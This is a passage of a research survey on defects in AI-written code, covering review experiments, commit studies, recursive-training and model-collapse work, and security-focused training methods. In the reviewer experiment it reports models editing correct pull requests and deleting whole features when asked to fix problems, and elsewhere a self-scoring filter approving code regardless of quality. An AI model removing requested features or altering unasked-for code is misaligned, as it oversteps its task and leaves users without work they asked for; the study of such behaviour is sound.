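CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's own company, detected all 31. The company had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having those rules in a form that software can check. Semgrep and SonarQube also accept custom rules, but someone has to write them. The free tools could do better than CodeAssure on defects that did not depend on a project rule. In one Python pull request, Pylint found all four calls that a change had broken, while CodeAssure reported only one.

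The result applies to defects like the `LOG_WARNING` one described earlier, which only people who know the project's plans would recognise. It is weak evidence of how many security holes analyzers catch, because standard rule sets cover many of those.

### AI and human reviewers

A language model can read a contributor guide and infer rules from the surrounding code. Wynter asked three models to review the same pull requests against the project's conventions and fix any problems. The table shows the number of runs in which the model repaired every planted defect and kept the new feature.

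| Type of planted defect | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from the code alone | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Project convention | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Dependency or process rule | 5 of 45 | 19 of 45 | 13 of 45 |
| Two or three defects together | 4 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The models almost always repaired defects that were evident from the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. They did much worse when they had to find a rule first. Fable 5.1, the largest model, removed the whole feature in 24 of the 45 runs on dependency and process rules, and might have scored higher on those rules otherwise.

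The models also changed code in which Wynter had planted no defects. On five correct pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. The instruction to fix any problems may have led the models to assume that there were some.

In another test, GitHub Copilot reviewed the pull requests with its default settings, and an agent then acted on its comments. The repair rate for Haiku was 40% with Copilot's review and 28% without it. For Sonnet, it was 46% with the review and 47% without it. Neither difference was significant. These rates depend on both what Copilot noticed and what the agent fixed, so they do not show how many defects Copilot caught.

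They also don't show how often an AI reviewer catches what a human reviewer would flag, since no person reviewed these pull requests. Measuring that would require running the AI reviewer on real pull requests that maintainers had already commented on, without showing it the comments, and counting how many of the same problems it raised. Even a perfect score would not show whether the AI reviewer catches defects that human reviewers miss.

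Human maintainers have an advantage with unwritten rules, which they may have made themselves, but they have limited time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, an Anthropic project to build a C compiler in which Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. At that speed, people are unlikely to have reviewed every line thoroughly. In more typical projects, people do review generated code. The paper cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged most pull requests written with Claude Code, often after people had revised them.

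Some familiar defects still get into codebases. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, Copilot added a function that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query. The unsafe query stayed in the code for several weeks before a maintainer removed it.

### AI-labelled commits in 6,299 repositories

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* measured how often such defects enter real projects and how many remain. Liu and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars for commits by five assistants: Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They identified these commits from Git records, which may show the assistant's own account, name or email address, or a line at the end of the commit message that names the assistant as co-author. They found 302,579 commits.

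This method rarely mislabels a commit. The researchers checked 100 by hand, and all 99 that were still available carried the right label. But it misses generated code that leaves no trace in Git, which probably includes most autocomplete suggestions and code pasted from a chat window. A labelled commit can also contain a person's edits.

For each commit, the researchers ran analyzers on the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from before and after the commit. They matched warnings between the two versions, allowing for lines that had moved. They counted each new warning on a line the commit had changed as an issue the commit introduced, and found 484,366 such issues.

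| Type of issue | Number | Share | Commits | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell (hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | Catching every kind of exception |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | Using a variable that does not exist |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | Building a file path from unchecked input |

The most common code smell is the one that hides every mail failure in the earlier sign-up function. The commits cannot show whether training caused assistants to write such code, because human programmers write it too.

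Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, but those commits had an average of about 17 issues each. The share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. People use the five assistants for different work, so this is not a fair ranking.

The same commits also fixed 439,817 old code smells, slightly more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The counting method favours fixes. A new issue counts only if it is on a changed line, but an old issue counts as fixed whenever it disappears, so deleting a block of old code counts as fixing every issue in it.

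#### How many issues remain

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The rate varied little with age:

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

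The flat rate suggests that people tend to remove an issue soon or leave it for a long time, because far fewer of the old issues would remain if people removed them at a steady pace. However, the age groups also come from different projects and versions of the assistants. In one case, maintainers of the archiving tool ArchiveBox took hours to fix a handler that hid errors. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, a call that used a nonexistent variable lasted 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which Devin wrote in December 2024, was still in place when the study ended.

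The true rate may well be higher than 22.7%. When someone deletes or completely rewrites a file, its issues count as resolved even if nobody noticed them. The search also covered every branch of a repository, so an issue on a branch that nobody merged would probably count as resolved. The researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their reported accuracy figures imply that 48 were still present, about twice the overall rate. This is possibly because a few commits added very many issues in files that people later removed, which pulled the overall rate down. About 14% of the checked warnings were false alarms.

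The study has no reliable human-only group for comparison, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. It therefore shows that defects in AI-labelled commits can persist for months, but not that they last longer than defects in human-written commits. Its three categories also leave out accessibility.

### Comparisons with human code from the same projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared probable AI code with human code from the same repositories. To find the AI code, they searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They took the human code from a period when the project had already matured but before the first sign of AI, choosing code in the same language, of similar length and from a nearby folder. The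 probable AI code consisted of 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files, each with one or two human counterparts.

CodeQL reported 10.04 problems per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. For high-risk problems, the rates were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52. Unused variables and unreachable code made up 44.6% of the findings in AI code and 51.0% in human code. If those shares apply to all the reported problems, these two types would account for roughly two-thirds of the overall gap. Problems with exception handling made up a larger share of the findings in AI code, which fits the large number of overly broad exception handlers in AI-labelled commits.

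High-risk problems were more common in AI code than in human code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but less common for C++, Java and Python. An average across languages can therefore hide a difference in a particular project.

The study compares human code with AI code that somebody chose to keep, often after editing it. Programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be unusually careful, or unusually inexperienced. The two studies also cover different ways of working, since most of these comments credit general chatbots, while the Git records used by Liu and colleagues often identify agents.

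Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used the same kind of comment to collect 7,703 files in February 2024. CodeQL found no catalogued weakness in 87.9% of them. That is much better than the 40% vulnerability rate for Copilot in 2021, but these files are closer to everyday code, much of which may never use a database or handle a password.

AI code looked worse in maintenance. Mao and colleagues found that in the 90 days after a commit, developers changed AI code more often than human code and kept changing it for longer. Later commits to the AI code were also slightly more likely to contain a fix. Most AI code needed little or no further work, so a minority of commits accounts for much of the difference. The choice of human code could also explain some of it, because those samples come from periods when the project was no longer growing quickly,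 and code written at a busier time would probably be changed more whoever wrote it.

### Estimates of how much code AI writes

Labels in Git or in comments cannot show the total share of code that AI writes, because many people don't add them. Google and Microsoft each said in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code, according to Liu and colleagues. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify AI code in public repositories from its text alone, using a combination of five existing detectors of AI-written text. It covered changes from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. The combined detector classified 25% of Java files and 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, with the other languages in between.

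These estimates are not reliable. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, the detector was right 72% of the time. Its published scores imply that it labels about 29% of human files as AI-written, so it would report an AI share of about 29% for a language with no AI code. If the same error rates held in real repositories, the true AI share would be about 39% for TypeScript and zero for Java. The detector also puts AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

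The errors weaken the paper's security findings too. Wang, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between vulnerabilities they attributed to AI and those they attributed to people. With so many files in the wrong group, a real difference would be hard to detect.

The abstract also says that nearly identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects because the projects' programmers use the same models. But the results include no count of these templates and no test of whether the projects copied them from a common source instead. The mistake that all six models made in the LocalAI task is better evidence of repetition, but it doesn't show how often the same flaw reaches separate projects.

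### Projects that adopted Cursor

Researchers can avoid labelling individual lines by studying whole projects before and after they start using an assistant. Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues did this for 807 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over the same period in comparable projects that did not adopt the tool. This removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general rise in program size.

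According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, adopting Cursor sped up development briefly, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. Complex code is harder to review and change, so later defects may be harder to find, whether a person or an assistant introduces them.

The method captures the effects of unlabeled AI code and indirect effects, such as people merging more changes than they can read, but it cannot separate them. It identifies adoption from signs such as a Cursor settings file in the repository, so a comparison project could contain code from programmers who use an assistant privately. That would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

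## Whether training on generated code amplifies the defects

Generated code that stays in a repository can influence later generated code in several ways. A model may repeatedly revise its own output within a session, a coding agent may build on code that other agents added to the project, and a developer may train the next model on the project's code. Training matters most because a pattern learned in training can appear in any project, including one with no generated code. The main question is whether training on generated code causes amplification, a rise in the share of defective code from one generation of training data to the next.

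### Ten revisions in one session

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten pieces of C and Java code for jobs such as hashing passwords and querying a database. Analyzers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in any of them. GPT-4o then revised each piece ten times, each time starting from the previous version, and nobody corrected the code in between. The researchers did this with each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions.

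| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Make the code more secure | 38 | 7 |

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities at the start of the process and 6.2 in the last three rounds. One database function began with parameterised queries. GPT-4o, asked only to improve the code, removed them in the second revision while simplifying the function, and by the fourth revision the function built its queries by joining strings.

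The results look worse than ordinary use because the original code had no known vulnerabilities, so at first a revision could only add them. Each new feature also adds code that could contain defects, and the study doesn't show how human programmers would have done after ten similar changes in a row. When the original code is flawed, another request can help, as it did for the outdated encryption settings in the trial by Mousavi and colleagues.

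Shukla and colleagues also report in their abstract that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five revisions, but they don't give the counts behind that figure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI programming tools, likewise concludes that iterative refinement makes vulnerabilities worse. Revision doesn't change the model, and it affects later models only if somebody publishes the revised code.

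### Agents that inherit generated code

An agent usually reads some of a project's files before it writes anything, so it can copy a flaw that an earlier agent left behind. Experiments by Wang, Huang and colleagues on deprecated calls suggest how strong such copying can be. The models they tested usually kept to whichever call the function's author had used.

Suppose each agent looks only at the latest code in a project and, in line with those results, writes the old call 80% of the time if that code contains it and 14% of the time otherwise. If every project starts with the old call, 80% of them have it in the next piece of code and 67% in the one after that, and the share then falls towards 41%. If every project starts with the new call, the share with the old call rises towards the same 41%. Copying at these rates would keep an old call in use for a while without spreading it to every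 project.

Real projects could behave differently, because agents read many files and write whole features, while the 2024 models completed single lines. The result that code stayed more complex after projects adopted Cursor is consistent with agents building on one another's work, but it has other possible explanations.

### A simple model of the training loop

The effect of generated code on later training data depends on how much of it there is and how often it has the defect. The defect rate in the next training set is:

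d′ = (1 − w)d + w[(1 − a)h + ag]

Here d is the defect rate in the current training set, w is the share of the next set that is new code, and a is the share of that new code written by AI. The defect rate is h in the new human code and g in the AI code that remains after all filtering. For SQL injection, each rate would be the share of database queries that are vulnerable, since most other code cannot contain the defect.

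The rate g depends in turn on the model and on the filters:

g/(1 − g) = k × s × d/(1 − d)

Both sides are odds, the chance of a defect divided by the chance of no defect, so a defect rate of 40% gives odds of 0.67. The factor k is 1 if defects are as common in a model's output as in its training data, and above 1 if they are more common. The factor s is the rate at which defective code passes the filters, divided by the rate for sound code. It is 0.5 for a reviewer who rejects half of the defective programs and none of the others, and 1 for a test suite that passes both kinds at the same rate.

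If people write the defect as often as it appears in the training set, so that h equals d, the first equation becomes d′ − d = wa(g − d). The defect rate then rises only if g is greater than d, which requires k × s to be greater than 1. The amounts of new code and AI code affect how fast the rate changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

If the defect rate is 40% in both the current training set and new human code, and the model multiplies the odds of the defect by 1.5, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1 and half of the AI code has the defect. If new code makes up 30% of the next training set and AI writes half of that new code, the defect rate is 45% in the new code and 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 45%, or 41.5%, in the whole set. With a filter that halves the odds, a third of the surviving AI code has the defect and the rate in the next training set is 39%.

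The change accumulates if developers repeat the process. Assume that people go on writing the defect 40% of the time:

| k × s | Next training set | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 39.0% | 34% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 41.5% | 50% |

Human-written code keeps the rate down. If AI wrote 90% of the new code instead of half, the rate would eventually reach 84% at a k × s of 1.5. If people also picked up the defect from their assistants, h would rise along with d, and the rate would approach 100%.

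#### Which numbers are measured

Most of the inputs are guesses, though earlier studies allow rough estimates of some.

| Quantity | In the example | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| d, rate in the training set | 40% | Known for a few defects and data sets. Semgrep flagged about 5% of the functions that Improta and colleagues collected |
| h, rate in new human code | 40% | Hard to isolate, because much AI code has no label |
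| a, AI share of new code | 50% | Rough estimates only |
| w, new code as a share of the next set | 30% | A guess |
| k, effect of the model | 1.5 | About 1.2 for all Semgrep findings in one small model; 0.7–1.2 for deprecated calls in seven older models |
| s, effect of the filters | 1 or 0.5 | About 0.86 for functional tests of GPT-5's Python programs; no good figure for human review |

The estimates of k compare the odds of a defect in a model's output with the odds in human code, using results from Improta and colleagues and from Wang, Huang and colleagues. The estimate of s uses the DualGauge study's results for GPT-5, and compares the odds of a security failure among its working programs with the odds among all its programs. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The estimates of k and s concern different defects and models, so multiplying them would not produce a forecast.

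The share of issues that survived in AI-labelled commits does not give a value for s either, because calculating s also requires knowing how much of the sound code in the same commits survived.

#### Why one value of k is too simple

Whether a model makes a pattern more or less common depends on how common the pattern already is. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises a pattern's frequency from 70% to 74%, but lowers it from 40% to 38%. If joined queries are the majority in old web scripts and a minority in code that uses a modern framework, the same model would make them more common in the scripts and rarer in the framework code. The average k therefore depends on how much code of each kind people ask for.

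*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this amplification with photographs of health workers. Nurses outnumber doctors two to one, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, and if its labels enter the next training set, the imbalance grows. If it instead labels a random two-thirds of the workers as nurses, the proportion stays the same.

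They also prove a limit on the growth. Suppose each round adds m human examples and n examples labelled by the model, and training never shifts the model's bias more than δ from the bias of its training data. The bias of the model's output then stays within δ × (m + n)/m of the human rate, however many rounds follow. In the example, m and n are equal, so the factor is 2. A k of 1.5 can shift a rate by at most about 10 percentage points, so the limit is about 20 points. The AI code in the example ends up with a defect rate of 60%, almost exactly 20 points above the human rate.

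### Five rounds of recursive training

Recursive training means training a model on the output of earlier models, over several rounds. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tried it with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, the researchers selected 5,000 of them, and they fine-tuned the model on that selection for 3,000 steps. They compared five ways of selecting:

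- No filter accepts everything.
- The compile filter accepts a program if Python can compile it.
- The quality filter requires at least 50 tokens and limits repetition.
- The perplexity filter has the model write 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter that the model itself finds most probable.
- The good-or-bad filter asks the model to judge each of 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter for which it most strongly prefers the word "good" to the word "bad".

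The compile and quality filters apply fixed rules, while the last two, which are self-scoring, depend on the model that wrote the code. The table shows scores on HumanEval+, which adds tests to the HumanEval problems. For the fixed and self-scoring filters, it gives the better score from each pair.

| Model | Start | No filter, round 5 | Best fixed filter, round 5 | Best self-scoring filter, round 5 |
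|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model finished below its starting score under every filter, and no filter was consistently best. Self-scoring did best for three of the four models on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with the filters in the table. Qwen2.5-Coder's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 23.8% to 0% when it trained without a filter.

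The differences between filters may well be due to chance. SantaCoder's three final scores correspond to 12, 13 and 17 of the benchmark's 164 problems. The researchers also reversed some of the compile filter's decisions at random. Qwen2.5-Coder kept 23% of its starting HumanEval score with no decisions reversed, 4% with 5% reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. If the reversals caused these differences, the score would be unlikely to drop at 5% and recover at 20%.

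The decline is much larger, but the repeated use of generated code may not explain all of it. Without a filter, SantaCoder lost about eight of its ten points in the first round. Its training loss after that round was 0.06, so it gave the tokens in its training set an average probability of about 94%. That suggests it had largely memorised the 5,000 programs, and memorising a small, narrow set can damage a model even when people wrote the code. Song and colleagues include no comparison model trained for just as long on human code.

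#### When a model approves everything it writes

Song and colleagues also prove a result about self-approval. Suppose a model writes program c with probability p(c), and a reviewer accepts it with probability r(c). The accepted programs then have this distribution:

q(c) = p(c)r(c)/Z

Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the reviewer has the same chance of accepting any program the model is likely to write, r(c) equals Z, the two cancel, and q equals p. For example, if 60% of a model's programs are sound and the model approves 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones, 60% of the approved programs are sound, so training on them is the same as training with no review.

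The theorem describes what happens if a reviewer stops distinguishing good code from bad, but doesn't show that self-review must reach that point. The researchers write that the good-or-bad filter gave higher scores as the models got worse, and came to approve code regardless of quality. Yet this filter produced the highest final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models.

The cancellation occurs whenever the reviewer treats defective and sound programs alike (s = 1 in the simple model), whether that reviewer is the model itself, a test suite or a person.

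Another of their results gives a condition under which AI review can safely replace human review. Suppose the AI reviewer's probability of accepting a program is always within e of the human's, and the human would accept at least a share z of the output. Then the two reviewers' distributions of accepted programs differ by at most 2e/(z − e), summed over all programs. If e is 5% and z is 50%, that is 0.22, so at most 11% of the mix changes. But e is the largest disagreement on any program, so if the human always rejects one kind of security hole and the AI always accepts it, e is 100% and the result guarantees nothing.

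#### How far the experiment applies to real repositories

No person reviewed the code for the fixed filters that Song and colleagues call "human-style". The filters checked only whether a program compiled, how long it was and how repetitive it was. The `sign_up` function would compile despite its joined query and deprecated call, and neither flaw makes a program shorter or more repetitive.

Even the evidence that the compile filter kept programs running is weaker than the reported 89.4% pass rate suggests. The researchers ran 500 programs from the tenth round, and only 11.4% finished without an error. Another 78% stopped because a library was missing, which the researchers counted as a pass. That is reasonable if the library exists and wasn't installed, but the code after the failed import never ran.

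The training data was also almost entirely generated, while a developer who collects public code gets a mixture of generated and human-written code. One test replaced 5% of the selected programs with fresh, verified ones. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on filtered generated code and 36% with no filter. A small amount of good data therefore does not reliably prevent the decline, but single runs vary so much that this result is only weak evidence that adding such data does harm.

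In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues ran a longer experiment with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Python samples, had it generate 50,000 new ones, and trained the next model only on those, continuing for ten generations. They then measured the perplexity of each generation's code under the first fine-tuned model, meaning how poorly that model predicted the code. The average perplexity and its spread both rose from one generation to the next.

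High perplexity means that the later code was unlike what the first model would have written. It could have been broken or just unusual. Evertz and colleagues suggest that such a decline might introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities, but they did not count any. The starting set was also at least partly model-generated, since it comes from a project in which StarCoder2 wrote its own training examples and software kept those that ran successfully.

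### The debate over model collapse

These experiments follow a method from research on text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects in later models, an effect they called model collapse. The models first lose rare patterns, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

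Repeated sampling shows why rare patterns disappear first. If the frequencies in each sample become the probabilities for drawing the next one, an outcome missing from one sample can never appear again. An outcome expected to appear five times in a sample is missing about 0.7% of the time, while one expected to appear once is missing 37% of the time. If the process repeats for long enough, only one outcome remains.

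*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that with N equally likely outcomes and samples of size D, total collapse takes on the order of D × log N rounds. With 1,000 outcomes and samples of size one million, that is about seven million rounds. On that basis, the paper argues that total collapse poses virtually no present threat, although rare patterns disappear much sooner.

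The exercise also discards all the old data each time. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add generated data to it. If the counting exercise kept its old data, no outcome in the original sample could ever reach zero. Keeping the old data is also closer to how public code grows, since most old repositories stay online when new ones appear.

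Later papers disagree on this. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% generated data can halt progress, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion can cause collapse. However, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) concludes from its own theoretical results that the spread of generated content need not make models worse over time.

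The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. One group asks whether errors grow without limit over repeated rounds of training. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model still improves when it gets more data, and a model can stop improving without getting worse. The papers also make different assumptions about how the generated data is selected. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which careless use of generated data led to collapse, while careful selection reduced the risk or even improved the model. Generated code has helped in practice. Song and colleagues cite Magicoder, a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 70.7% on HumanEval after training on problems that a GPT model had written from snippets of real code.

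### Why a stable model can still pass on a defect

A proof that models will not collapse would not settle whether training on generated code amplifies defects. Collapse is a loss of quality or variety, and researchers usually measure it with test scores or perplexity. A joined query passes the tests, and it also has low perplexity because programmers write it so often. In the example where k × s is 1.5, the defect rate could rise from 40% to 50% while the model's test scores stayed the same or improved.

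Collapse to a single outcome can also happen when sampling is not biased towards the defect. In the counting exercise, each sample is a fair draw, so each outcome's share stays the same on average. If 40% of the original outcomes have the defect, there is a 40% chance that the remaining outcome has it and a 60% chance that the defect disappears.

Outside programming, researchers have found that a model's biases can grow while it remains useful. Taori and Hashimoto retrained an image classifier on a mixture of human labels and its own, and it became both more accurate and more biased. In their tests of language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over rounds of retraining. The increase was much smaller when the models' text was sampled than when it was generated with beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

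Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked a gender bias over five rounds of training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on short professional biographies, then had it continue the first 30 tokens of each one and used the results as the next training set, so about half of each text was generated. They tested whether the model recognised a person's job equally well for men and women. When they trained a fresh copy of the model each round, the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 17.9 on their scale, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 42.1% to 39.1%.

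The gap did not grow steadily. Nearly all of the increase came in the first round, which took the gap to 17.5, and by the third round the gap had fallen to 14.2. In another version, each round continued training the same model, and the prompts contained three sample biographies. The gap peaked at 18.8 and ended at 13.5, about where it began. By then, accuracy on MMLU had dropped to roughly chance. The study supports the idea that a bias can grow before general quality falls very far, but not that it grows with every round.

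A limited literature search found no experiment that tracks security weaknesses in code over several rounds of training, and none of the recursive-training experiments described here measured accessibility failures or deprecated calls. A suitable experiment would start with human-written code with a known defect rate, add a realistic share of generated code each round, and test the output for defects as well as function. It would also need a control, a copy of the model trained only on human-written code.

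Comparisons of commercial models can't show whether training on generated code amplifies defects. Yan and colleagues found higher vulnerability rates in GPT-4o than in the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and in Llama 3 models than in the older CodeLlama. Amplification would produce that result, but so would other differences, such as CodeLlama's specialisation in code. Yan and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a comparison of eight models.

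### What could keep the defect rate down

Developers often can't leave generated code out of the training set because they can't identify it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* points out that nobody can be certain where an individual example came from. Much code is also a mixture, because people and assistants edit each other's work. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), published remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the whole process, knows which model produced the data, or has labels for it. A developer who collects public code meets none of these conditions.

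Removing AI code from the training set lowers the defect rate only if the AI code has the defect more often than the human code. In the example with an effective filter, a third of the surviving AI code has the defect, compared with 40% of the human code. Removing the AI code would therefore leave the next training set with a defect rate of 40% instead of 39%.

Some generated code seems to be cleaner than human code. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, AI code had fewer problems overall but about as many high-risk ones, and GPT-4o did slightly better on accessibility than the programmers whose code it replaced. If those results are typical, training on generated code would reduce minor defects, slightly reduce accessibility failures, and leave the rate of serious security problems about the same.

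A filter that looks for the defect itself can work whether a person or a model wrote the code. Suppose that a developer's analyzer removes 60% of the joined queries from the whole training set and no sound ones. A rate of 41.5% would fall to 22%, which would more than offset many rounds of slow growth. Developers clean their data, but they mostly don't disclose which security or accessibility checks they run, if any. An analyzer would still miss defects that depend on context, such as an inaccurate image description.

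### New interfaces start with few examples

The defect rate for a deprecated call is highest on the day maintainers announce its replacement, because practically all existing code uses the old call. People can read the announcement and switch, but an assistant without access to current documentation has few examples of the new call to learn from. Even a model that reproduces its training data faithfully will therefore slow the switch to the new call.

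Suppose that after the announcement people still write the old call 40% of the time, and that assistants write it exactly as often as it appears in their training data. New code again makes up 30% of each training set. The share of old calls in the data then depends on how much of the new code AI writes:

| AI-written share of new code | Old calls after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
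| None | 82% | 54% |
| 50% | 91% | 71% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

The rate of deprecated calls falls with each round of retraining, so the defect is not amplified here. But when AI writes 90% of the new code, four rounds barely lower the rate, and by then the maintainers may have deprecated the replacement too. The rate would fall even more slowly if programmers who rely on an assistant never learned that the new call exists.

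*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) describes a similar problem for languages with little written material, where generated text can more easily overwhelm the real data. New interfaces have one advantage over such languages, because their maintainers can immediately publish documentation and examples for agents to look up.

The table's numbers are illustrative. Researchers could test the idea by comparing how quickly a replacement function spreads through projects with many AI-labelled commits and through similar projects with few. Once the maintainers remove the old function, the tests that used to pass code calling it begin to filter that code out.

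## Ways to make training and tools respond to these defects

Maintainers will eventually remove most deprecated functions, but they won't remove string joining or the ability to leave form fields unlabelled. Developers and users can address such defects through the training data, the reward, the instructions to the model, or checks on the code it has written. Changing the data or the reward requires retraining the model, which usually only its developer can do, but every user then benefits. Anyone can add an instruction or a check, but it adds work to every request.

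### Training on secure and insecure versions of the same code

Improta and colleagues cut flagged output by 63% by removing flagged functions from the fine-tuning data. But this filtering doesn't show the model how a secure function differs from an insecure one that does the same job.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, used 803 pairs of programs that do show this. Each pair carries out one instruction in two ways, for example with a parameterised query and with a joined one. Their method, SecVecCoder, trains one copy of a model to prefer the secure versions and another to prefer the vulnerable ones. Subtracting the original model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from each copy's weights gives two sets of changes, which the method combines:

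new weights = original + secure change − θ × insecure change

If a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.53 in the secure copy and falls to 0.46 in the vulnerable one, the changes are +0.03 and −0.04. With θ at 0.5, the new weight is 0.55. The developer can adjust θ later without further training.

This works only if the two copies changed in different ways. After ordinary fine-tuning on whole programs, 86–96% of the changed weights had moved in the same direction in both copies, presumably because both had mostly learned to write that style of program. Wang, Das and colleagues therefore concentrated the training on the tokens where the two versions differ. The overlap then fell to 13–21% in four of the six models, and to about half in the other two.

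On CodeGuard+, a benchmark of short security-sensitive tasks, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The altered models ran at almost the same speed as the originals. But the main test has only 17 tasks, such as adding a user's message to a database, and the largest model tested has 7 billion parameters. The tasks are far simpler than those in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where much stronger models failed to follow unstated policies.

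### Program analysis as part of the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, make security part of the reward. Their method, REAL, runs a detector on each program the model writes. For SQL injection, the detector traces each value from where a user enters it to where the program queries the database, and flags any path without a safeguard. The program gets a quality score of 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Its functional score is the share of tests it passes. The reward is the average of the two scores, or −1 if the program doesn't run. For maintainability, the detector is MyPy, which checks for missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python.

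For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that passed both the tests and the detector rose from 59% to 86% on SafeSQL, a set of 85 database tasks. On SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 types of weakness, it rose from 11% to 62%. It rose by the same amount on APPS+, which measures maintainability. Ordinary fine-tuning on known good solutions reached 73%, 46% and 47%, respectively.

The same detector supplied the reward and graded the results, so these figures probably overstate the gain in security. Yao and colleagues also tried security tests as the reward. The detector-trained models did better, but the detector graded that comparison too. They designed the detector to flag too much rather than too little, so the training may also have discouraged some harmless code. And a fully type-labelled program can still be hard to maintain.

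#### The same models trained on tests alone

Yao and colleagues also trained each model on the functional score alone, keeping the rest of the training the same. Studies of test-based rewards usually lack this kind of before-and-after comparison. The table, calculated from their published rates, shows the share of working programs in which the detector found nothing, before and after that training.

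| Tasks | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL (SQL injection) | 49% → 3% | 45% → 7% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ (17 weakness types) | 29% → 12% | 39% → 27% | 37% → 37% |
| APPS+ (type checking) | 25% → 30% | 20% → 20% | 18% → 18% |

The APPS+ results are close to the ideal case described earlier, in which a test-based reward does not change the mix of passing programs. On SafeSQL, safe queries almost disappeared. The newly solved tasks can't explain this, because the number of clean programs from the largest model, whether or not they worked, fell from 75 of 85 to 5.

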